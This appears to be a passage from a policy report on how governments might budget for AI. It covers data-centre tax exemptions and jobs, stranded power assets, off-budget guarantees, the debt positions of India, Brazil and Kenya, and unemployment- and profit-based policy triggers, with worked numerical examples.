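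Data centres employ many people during construction but few afterwards. JLARC found that construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, and that a typical building needs about 1,500 workers at the peak and about 50 once it opens.

Data centres tend to go to areas that are already growing, so the Brookings study compared places that received them with places where companies announced one and then cancelled. It found that a first large data centre brought roughly 100 to 200 local jobs, left wages unchanged and raised house prices by 2% to 5%. A Georgia Tech study described by Hong found larger gains, with employment up 3.5% and wages up 5%, but electricity prices also rose about 5%. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting gains in employment, with higher power prices appearing later.

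Published job figures can overstate an exemption's effect. In December 2025 Georgia's auditors credited the exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent ones. Three weeks later they cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641. The state's public broadcaster reported that the auditors gave no explanation (GPB, 2026). The new figures are 30% of the old ones, so the auditors evidently first counted every data centre in the state, including the 70% that would have come without the exemption.

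Property taxes can give a county a good reason to want a data centre. In Loudoun County, Virginia, property taxes on data centres supplied 31% of local tax revenue, and JLARC found that the county had used the money to lower tax rates on homes and build up reserves. How much a county collects depends heavily on its tax rate. The same $150 million of equipment would bring one Virginia county $10.8 million over five years and another only $0.4 million. A county that relies on one industry for a third of its revenue also risks a budget shortfall if that industry shrinks.

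The exemption shifts money from the state to local governments. Virginia's tax department expects $5.3 billion from two years of investment, of which local governments receive $3.6 billion, but the state bears about three-quarters of the exemption's cost.

### Building too early and too late

A government or power company that builds for AI too early may have to pay for assets that nobody uses. Suppose a company builds a $2 billion power plant for a data centre and the developer then cancels. At 7% a year for interest and depreciation, the plant costs $140 million a year. If the company spreads that over a million other customers, each pays $140 more a year. JLARC identifies this risk in Virginia and adds that a single unpaid data-centre bill could bankrupt one of the state's small, customer-owned electricity co-operatives.

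Cancellations are common enough to worry about. More than 100 American communities have imposed moratoriums on data centres, according to Brookings. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch warned in July that a correction in the AI market was one of the two main short-term risks to credit worldwide. A fall in AI investment would leave many plants and lines without customers at the same time.

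Building late also costs money. In the first example, a £1 billion power line that stood idle for a year would cost the country £70 million, while one that opened a year late would cost it £80 million in lost gains. The two risks are about equal for an asset that lasts for decades. A chip that waits a year for a power connection, however, loses a fifth or more of its useful life, so a government's most expensive mistake is to buy computers before it has secured the electricity for them.

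### Costs that stay off the budget

Guarantees let a government support an investment without spending anything at first. Suppose it guarantees £1 billion that a company borrows to build a data centre. Under cash accounting, this adds nothing to the budget at first. If the company defaulted and lenders recovered 40% of their money, the government would pay £600 million. With a one-in-ten chance of default, the expected cost is £60 million. Guaranteeing ten data centres would not spread the risk much, because a slump in AI could make all ten companies default while tax receipts from share prices were also falling.

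Long contracts with private companies can also hide government borrowing. Suppose a company spends £1 billion on a computing centre, wants a 7% return, and signs a 15-year contract to supply the government. The government pays about £110 million a year. If it had borrowed the money itself at 4%, it would have paid about £90 million a year, but the £1 billion would have appeared in the national debt. The extra £20 million a year may be worth paying if the contract makes the company replace obsolete chips at its own expense, but if the government has to pay whatever happens, it has in effect borrowed at a higher rate.

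State-owned companies and funds create similar risks. Bove reports that the Qatar Investment Authority has announced a $20 billion computing project, equal to 9% of the country's GDP. South Korea spends about 0.4% of GDP on AI, but its new sovereign wealth fund plans to invest 5.7% of GDP over five years, almost entirely in AI, chips and other high technology. Moody's calls governments' resulting exposure "indirect but potentially material". When such projects fail, the cost is usually added to public debt through the "stock-flow adjustments" that already account for much of the IMF's projected rise in world debt.

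### Ordinary public works

AI may also reduce the return on public works unrelated to it. Suppose the £1 billion in the first example paid for a commuter railway instead of a power line. If a quarter of the expected passengers did not use it because AI had cut office jobs in the city, the return would fall from 15% to about 11%. The budget would then lose about £31 million a year instead of £17.5 million. AI could also have the opposite effect, since a growing economy might need more railways, and a ministry has to commit to building decades before it knows which will happen.

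Automation also makes public works less effective at creating jobs in a slump. *AI and Fiscal Policy* (Chakraborty and Sinha, 2025) describes research by Ebeke and Eklou on 18 European countries. In countries that had adopted many industrial robots, extra government spending created about half as many jobs, and low-skilled workers lost most from the change. The research concerns factory robots, so it is only a rough guide to AI. But a government that expects a building programme to employ displaced office workers should not rely on job figures from earlier recessions.

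### Countries with costly borrowing

Moody's thinks AI could raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries, but that governments will have to pay for much of the infrastructure first. Those with weak finances must choose between "higher near-term fiscal risk and delaying participation in AI-driven growth opportunities". Few infrastructure projects achieve the returns needed by a government that borrows at 8% and collects 15% of extra GDP (see the first table).

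The speed at which an economy grows changes how much this matters, as IMF projections for three countries show.

| | Deficit, 2025 (% of GDP) | Debt, 2025 (% of GDP) | Debt, 2031 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 7.4 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| Brazil | 8.1 | 93.3 | 106.5 |
| Kenya | 6.4 | 69.3 | 75.1 |

India and Brazil have similar deficits, yet India's debt ratio falls and Brazil's rises. If only the deficit changes the debt, the 2026 figures imply that GDP in cash terms grows by nearly 11% in India and about 5% in Brazil. India can therefore afford some investments that fail the self-financing test, because growth shrinks the resulting debt relative to GDP. This depends on growth staying this fast. If India's cash GDP grew by 8% in 2026 instead, its debt ratio would rise by about one percentage point.

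India's case for investing in AI is strongest where the investment directly raises tax revenue. Suppose Indian governments collect 18% of extra GDP in tax and borrow at 7%. A power line with a 15% return would bring in tax worth 2.7% of its cost each year, while interest and depreciation would come to 10%. By contrast, the government keeps all the money recovered by software that finds unpaid tax. Moody's, citing IMF data, says AI could raise revenue by up to 1.3% of GDP in countries that enforce their taxes poorly.

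According to Chakraborty, India uses AI to find companies that claim sales-tax refunds through false registrations, Malta attributes €400 million of tax revenue in 2024 to predictive AI, and Romania reports a rise of up to 1% in VAT receipts. These figures don't show how much ordinary inspectors would have found without the software. The Netherlands has had a scandal over biased fraud-detection algorithms.

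AI could also reduce India's borrowing a little. The central government borrows money to transfer to the states, and the money often sits unused in their accounts. If 1 trillion rupees lay idle for three months, interest at 7% would cost 17.5 billion rupees. Chakraborty suggests using AI to predict when departments will need the money and releasing it only then.

Brazil's choice concerns private data centres. *Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate by FGV Projetos, a Brazilian consultancy, that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would bring R$25 billion of investment, 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent jobs. A data-centre company and a gas company commissioned the study, and its count of permanent jobs includes those at suppliers and other local businesses. That count is about ten times the number Brookings found around a first large data centre in the United States. If equipment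 made up 68% of the investment, as in Virginia, and Brazil waived a 10% tax on that equipment, the lost tax would come to about R$900,000 per permanent job, even on the consultancy's figures.

A government like Kenya's, with a growing debt ratio and a deficit that barely shrinks, can rent computing from abroad instead of buying it. Renting sends money out of the country every year, but the foreign owner bears the loss when the chips become obsolete. Power lines and internet connections are harder to rent. Chakraborty, drawing on a World Bank report, recommends subsidies for connectivity in emerging economies. Schools, clinics and shops would still use the connections even if AI mattered less than investors expect.

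## How to plan when the effects are unknown

A policy that suits the most likely future may do badly in others, so finance ministries need taxes, benefits and levels of debt that hold up reasonably well in several, just as internet connections are useful with or without AI. Ministries still need forecasts, because a budget has to contain one figure for next year's tax receipts.

Suppose a ministry expects AI to raise growth enough to pay for a tax cut of 1% of GDP. If it cuts taxes now and the growth doesn't come, its debt will be roughly 10% of GDP higher after ten years. If it waits two years to see whether growth rises, taxpayers miss two years of the tax cut, but the ministry can still cut taxes then. Its choice would depend on how much it trusts its forecast.

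David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee in July that two recent Nobel prizewinners disagree completely about AI's effect on productivity. He said Daron Acemoglu expects it to be negligible, while Philippe Aghion expects it to be enormous (*OBR*, 2026).

The table sets some of the policies from earlier sections against three possible futures.

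| Policy | AI disappoints | AI raises growth and pay | AI displaces workers and raises profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance for everyone | Low cost, useful in ordinary recessions | Low cost | Pays out quickly, but only for months |
| Taxing pay and investment income more equally | Raises some revenue | Raises some revenue | Raises much more revenue |
| Less public debt | Softens the blow from higher interest rates | Proves to have been unnecessary | Leaves room to borrow for support |
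| Buying shares with borrowed money | Loses money while tax receipts fall | Probably gains | Gains most |
| A full basic income | Too expensive | More affordable, but little needed | Most useful, if the government can tax the profits |

Better unemployment insurance and more equal taxes would not be a serious mistake in any of these futures, although higher taxes on capital could discourage some investment in all of them. The last two policies are riskier because they depend on a particular future.

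### The case for acting early

In "We Must Act Now" (July 2026), more than 200 economists called for urgent policies to help workers. They warned that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026).

Dynan and colleagues argue for small early measures because AI's effects could be very large, and governments are slow to notice economic change and slower to legislate for it. They add that such measures cost little and that some policies may become impossible once wealth and influence have concentrated. Critics can challenge each of these premises.

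AI's effects might be small, perhaps because the public resists it. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. The effects might also be large but harmless. AI could help less-educated workers most, or people might earn more and choose to work less, and neither would create much demand for new policies.

Early action can still be justified despite this objection, because preparing for an unlikely disaster can be worthwhile. Suppose a permanent job-search and wage-insurance service costs $500 million a year, or $5 billion over a decade. If AI then displaced 17 million people and the service shortened each person's job search by a month, the government would save about $2,750 a person in benefits and lost tax, or $47 billion in total. The service would be worth its cost if the chance of displacement on that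 scale was above 11%. If it helped only a quarter of those people, the chance would have to be above 43%. The decision therefore depends as much on how well the service works as on forecasts of AI.

The "China shock" is the main evidence that governments respond slowly. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and competition from its exports closed many American factories over the following decade. The best-known study of the damage, by economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in 2013. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy debate came only after the social and economic harm had become entrenched.

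Economists are watching AI much more closely than they watched Chinese imports, and Congress can move fast. In March 2020 it passed emergency unemployment benefits two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. But everyone could see the pandemic, whereas a gradual loss of clerical jobs across thousands of offices would be harder to notice, as the China shock was. Very fast change would instead leave governments little time to respond. Baroness Penn told the Lords hearing that such change might be far along soon after the first signals.

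The weakest assumption behind starting with a small programme is that it can easily grow. Trade Adjustment Assistance existed throughout the China shock, but it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, and Congress had to keep renewing it. Dynan and colleagues propose a modernised version on a limited scale. It would need rules that let it expand without a new law.

Payments are also easier to expand than advice. If each adviser can look after 100 people, a pilot for 50,000 workers needs 500 advisers, while a programme for 17 million needs 170,000. Computers can apply a payment formula to 17 million people almost as easily as to 50,000. A government that wants to expand an early measure later should therefore begin with the payment systems. Equitable Growth warns that sweeping displacement would call for more than unemployment insurance, so even a programme that expanded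 well would not cover the worst case.

Dynan and colleagues fear that if AI's gains go mostly to wealthy owners of capital, waiting for proof of this would let vested interests block a response. But waiting could also make a response easier, because concentrated wealth makes taxing the rich more popular. The United States raised its top income tax rates steeply during the Depression and both world wars. Governments that bought shares early would not necessarily get a bargain, because prices already reflect what investors expect from AI, and the Office for Budget Responsibility describes American valuations as elevated.

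Governments sometimes limit their own options. The UK's *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) repeated a promise to keep the main corporation tax rate at or below 25% until the next election, to give companies certainty. If income moved quickly from wages to profits before then, ministers could not raise the rate above 25% without breaking that promise.

### The case for waiting

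A government that waits can aim its policies at the problems that appear. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* similarly argues for targeted, adaptive measures over sweeping ones, because AI will affect some workers far more than others. Waiting also avoids spending on programmes that turn out to be unnecessary, some of which would be hard to abolish once people relied on them.

Waiting is useful only if the government might learn something that would change its decision. American data over the next year may show whether young workers in exposed jobs recover along with everyone else. That would help a government decide on a large retraining programme, but not on whether unemployment insurance should cover part-time workers, who lose jobs in every recession. The case for waiting is therefore strong for a basic income, a large wealth fund or a tax on AI, and weak for repairs to existing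 benefits.

### What limited fiscal room adds

Every early measure competes for money with cutting debt, which is also cheaper to do early. The OBR found that Britain needs to improve its primary balance by 3.8% of GDP, and that waiting until the early 2050s would roughly double the improvement needed.

The British government estimates that every extra £1 billion it borrows today will add £150 million a year to its interest bill in 30 years' time. With inflation at 2%, that is about £83 million in today's money. At that rate, borrowing £2 billion a year for ten years to fund a programme would cost future taxpayers about £1.7 billion a year in today's money.

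This cost is real but small beside the main problem. An improvement of 3.8% of GDP is about £120 billion a year at the present size of the economy, so a £2 billion programme would add one-sixtieth to the task. A government short of money can afford one or two cheap preparations for AI. But other departments have £2 billion proposals too, and funding thirty of them would increase the task by half.

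The main objection to cutting debt early is that AI may make future taxpayers much richer than today's, in which case spending cuts now would take from poorer people to help richer ones. Dynan and colleagues explain that the prospect of faster growth is a reason for today's generation to spend more, but higher returns on investment are a reason to save more. They conclude that standard models give no ready guidance on whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

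Miles told the Lords that there might be quite a high chance that Britain will not need the fiscal tightening, but doubted that anyone should "roll the dice" for the next generation and called this almost a moral question. Counting on growth that never arrives is the worse mistake, because the government then has to make larger cuts later, possibly when lenders are already nervous. A government that cuts its debt before AI brings rapid growth can lower taxes or borrow more afterwards.

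### Planning tools compared

| Tool | Cost while nothing happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in official forecasts | Almost none | Show ministers what could go wrong | Commit nobody to doing anything |
| Larger margin against fiscal rules | Higher taxes or lower spending | Works against any shock | Ordinary bad news uses it up |
| Reserve fund | The same, plus a small interest loss | Cash is ready when lenders are nervous | Politicians may spend it early |
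| Pilot that can grow | Small | Staff and systems already exist | May not work at a larger scale |
| Sunset clause | None | Ends policies that nobody needs | Can end them at the wrong time |
| Trigger | None until it starts | Needs no new law in a crisis | Depends on a single statistic |

Scenarios help most when they combine effects that would occur together. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates the effects of several changes separately. Productivity growth that is 0.5 points a year faster would cut British borrowing by about £50 billion a year by 2030–31. A one-point fall in the effective tax rate, which would happen if about five points of GDP shifted from wages to profits, would cost £38 billion a year by 2031–32. Interest rates one point higher would cost £16 billion. An AI boom might bring all three, and a crude sum leaves the government about £4 billion a year worse off despite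 the faster productivity growth.

A margin is the amount by which a government expects to beat its own fiscal rule. Britain's margin of £15 billion in the October 2026 forecast gave it a 56% chance of meeting its main rule, which requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. A 60% chance would need a margin of about £25 billion, and a 70% chance about £50 billion. Chancellors since 2010 have kept an average margin of close to £30 billion.

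At the OBR's tax rates on wages and profits, the £15 billion margin would disappear if wages fell by a little over two percentage points of GDP. It could easily disappear even without AI. Half of the OBR's borrowing forecasts since 2010 have been wrong by more than £34 billion after three years. In November 2025 ministers said they had more than doubled their margin, which the OBR put at about £22 billion. Eleven months later a third of it had gone, mostly because of inflation and interest rates.

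A reserve fund works like a margin, but the money sits in an account. If a government borrows £10 billion at 4% and keeps it in safe assets that pay 3.5%, the fund costs £50 million a year. Repaying debt would save that money, but the government would then have to persuade lenders to supply the cash again in a crisis. Ireland is paying 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 into a more ambitious fund. Much of the money comes from corporation tax on American multinationals, revenue that Irish ministers think could vanish as quickly as it came. Other countries could save part of their AI-related capital gains tax in the same way, but a government with a large deficit would in effect be saving borrowed money.

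Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date, have a poor record. Congress often renews tax cuts that were supposed to expire, yet it let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse a few months before ChatGPT appeared. A better clause would require an evaluation before the end date or keep a programme open while unemployment was high.

Fiscal rules need exceptions for emergencies, but these usually assume a sudden shock, such as a war or a pandemic. AI displacing workers over fifteen years might never qualify. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (September 2026) considers both the margins governments keep against their fiscal rules and how hard the rules should be to change. Britain recently moved the test of its fiscal rule from the fifth year of the forecast to the third. This should help with AI because a chancellor has less scope to keep postponing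 savings until after a boom forecast for five years' time.

### A trigger based on unemployment

A trigger is a legal rule that starts or enlarges a policy when a published statistic crosses a set level. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance could start if unemployment stayed above a threshold. It is hard to find a statistic that rises when people need the help and not at other times.

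A law could pay for a year's retraining, at $10,000 a person, once the unemployment rate has averaged 6% for three months. If the American labour force is 170 million, an unemployment rate of 4.5% means 7.65 million people are out of work.

If high oil prices caused an ordinary recession and pushed unemployment to 7%, the trigger would start the retraining. It would cost about $43 billion if all 4.25 million newly unemployed people enrolled, even though many of them would have returned to similar jobs within a year. This false alarm would matter much less if the trigger started longer unemployment benefits instead, because those are useful in any recession.

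The same threshold can miss people who give up looking for work, because the official unemployment rate leaves them out. Suppose AI displaces 5 million people and 4 million of them stop looking. Unemployment is then 8.65 million out of a labour force of 166 million, or 5.2%, which is too low to trigger the retraining. If all 5 million had kept looking, the rate would have been 7.4%. Similarly, in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, the unemployment rate rises by two percentage points while labour force participation falls by four.

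Slow displacement delays the help. If unemployment rises by 0.2 points a year, the rate takes seven and a half years to reach 6%. By then Americans will have spent almost 10 million more years out of work than if the rate had not risen. If displaced workers find new jobs fairly quickly, unemployment may never rise enough to trigger the help. For example, if AI displaces 1% of workers every year and each takes six months to find a job, unemployment rises by only half a point and stays there, even though a tenth of the workforce loses a job within ten years.

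| Case | Result with a 6% threshold | Repair | Drawback of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recession | Starts when few people need retraining | Also require GDP to be above its previous peak | Help comes later |
| Workers stop looking | Never starts | Use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job | Leaves out new graduates |
| Slow displacement | Starts after seven and a half years | Measure from a fixed starting level and raise support in half-point steps | More false alarms |

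The GDP condition works because output falls in an ordinary recession but should keep rising if machines are replacing workers. However, it would also have started the retraining in 2011, when American GDP had recovered from the financial crisis but unemployment was still about 9%. AI had not caused that unemployment, though many of the people affected did need help.

The employment rate among people aged 25 to 54 reflects job losses even when workers stop looking for work, and students and pensioners don't distort it. About 130 million Americans are in that age group, so the loss of 5 million jobs among them would lower the rate by nearly four percentage points. But the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns people aged 22 to 25, so a law would need a separate measure for them.

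A trigger that compares unemployment with its recent past detects recessions well but misses slow change. The economist Claudia Sahm's rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.2 points a year, the rule would never signal a recession. American law automatically extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, but usually only if the rate is also higher than in the previous two years. After the 2008–09 recession, unemployment stayed high without rising, so Congress had to let states compare it with an earlier year to keep the benefits going.

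Basing the trigger on jobs exposed to AI could also raise a false alarm. Meng and Chen found similar gaps between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

### A trigger based on profits

Dynan and colleagues also suggest that the government could start buying shares when capital's share of national income passes a set level. This has the same faults. Employees' pay fell below half of American national income in 2026, so a 2023 law with a 50% threshold would already have started the purchases, although most of the rise in profits came before AI was common in workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labor's share is still 52.8%, so whether the purchases had started would depend only on which statistic the law used.

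The threshold could also miss workers' loss of income if AI companies sold their services at cost or booked their profits abroad, because capital's share at home might not rise much. And by the time that share had clearly risen, stock prices probably would have too, so the government would buy late and pay more.

Averaging the figure over three years would prevent some false alarms. So would subtracting depreciation, because part of the income from short-lived chips only pays to replace them. The law could instead use tax receipts as a share of GDP to catch profits that move abroad, but tax changes would then affect the trigger. The best way to deal with a late trigger is to make small purchases every year from the start and use the trigger only to speed them up.

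Governments also need to budget for every trigger. Suppose a programme would cost $100 billion if it started, and the chance of that is one in five. A forecast based only on the most likely path records no cost, while one that averages over all the paths records $20 billion. The first method makes triggers, like guarantees, look free. If the programme starts, the government has to pay for it when tax receipts are already falling, so a government that relies on triggers also needs a larger fiscal margin.

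### What governments are doing

Official forecasters include AI in their projections only as a modest increase in annual productivity growth: 0.2 percentage points at the Office for Budget Responsibility and 0.1 at the CBO. Neither figure accounts for a large loss of jobs. According to Dynan and colleagues, the CBO has published no estimate of AI's effect beyond the coming decade, although its long-term projections cover thirty years.

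The detailed scenarios in the OBR's October forecast are about energy prices. Its closest scenario to job displacement, from March, has unemployment peaking at about 7% and adding an average of £20 billion a year to borrowing, but it describes an ordinary downturn. In July the OBR estimated what Britain would lose if the wage share halved, but this was a study of a possible risk and did not change the forecast.

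The OBR is also looking for early signs of AI's effects in the data. It expects productivity growth to speed up first in industries that produce AI and then in those that use it. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% in 2016–19. But growth also picked up in hotels, restaurants and shops, which probably use AI less, so the pattern does not yet point to AI. Only 30% of British businesses said in September that they used AI, though that was twice the share two years earlier.

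When the Lords asked what signals to watch for, Miles suggested companies that cut hiring sharply despite being optimistic about demand for their products. Miles saw no obvious signs of this in July. Tom Josephs, another member of the OBR's committee, said its next long-term report might examine education spending and adaptation to climate change, and that it was open to other ideas.

The Treasury has to reply formally to the OBR's reports on long-term risks. The UK government's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) came out in June 2025, and the reply to the following year's report came out in November. The summary of the November reply covers the OBR's subjects that year, which were pensions, climate change and the government's own assets and debts, and does not mention AI. The July 2026 report does deal with AI and the tax base, so the reply to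 it is the natural place for the Treasury to set out a plan.

Some measures ministers have taken for other reasons would still help. In November 2025 they raised taxes on dividends, savings and property income to narrow the gap with taxes on work. They also tightened controls on guarantees and published guidance on private debts that the government might feel forced to take over in a crisis, as it did with the banks. Those controls could matter if data-centre companies failed. In October 2026 a new chancellor announced a less generous version of the triple lock on state pensions from April 2030. This removes much of the risk that pensions would keep rising faster than wages if AI held pay down, but the government's planned expansion of social care could use up the savings.

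Most new official work on AI and jobs is evidence gathering. In January 2026 the British government announced a unit to study AI and the future of work. The White House called for a research hub on the subject in the Department of Labor in its AI plan of July 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published its list of exposed occupations. Ministers can learn from this work that something is happening, but it does not commit anyone to act. The trigger laws that Dynan and colleagues describe and Litan's costed plan for transition insurance are still researchers' proposals.

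Lawmakers have also tried asking employers. Since March 2025, New York State has required companies that file notice of a mass layoff to say whether automation was a cause. Few said yes in the first year, which may mean that AI caused few layoffs or that employers saw no advantage in admitting it. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in November 2025 would require large employers nationwide to report layoffs linked to AI.
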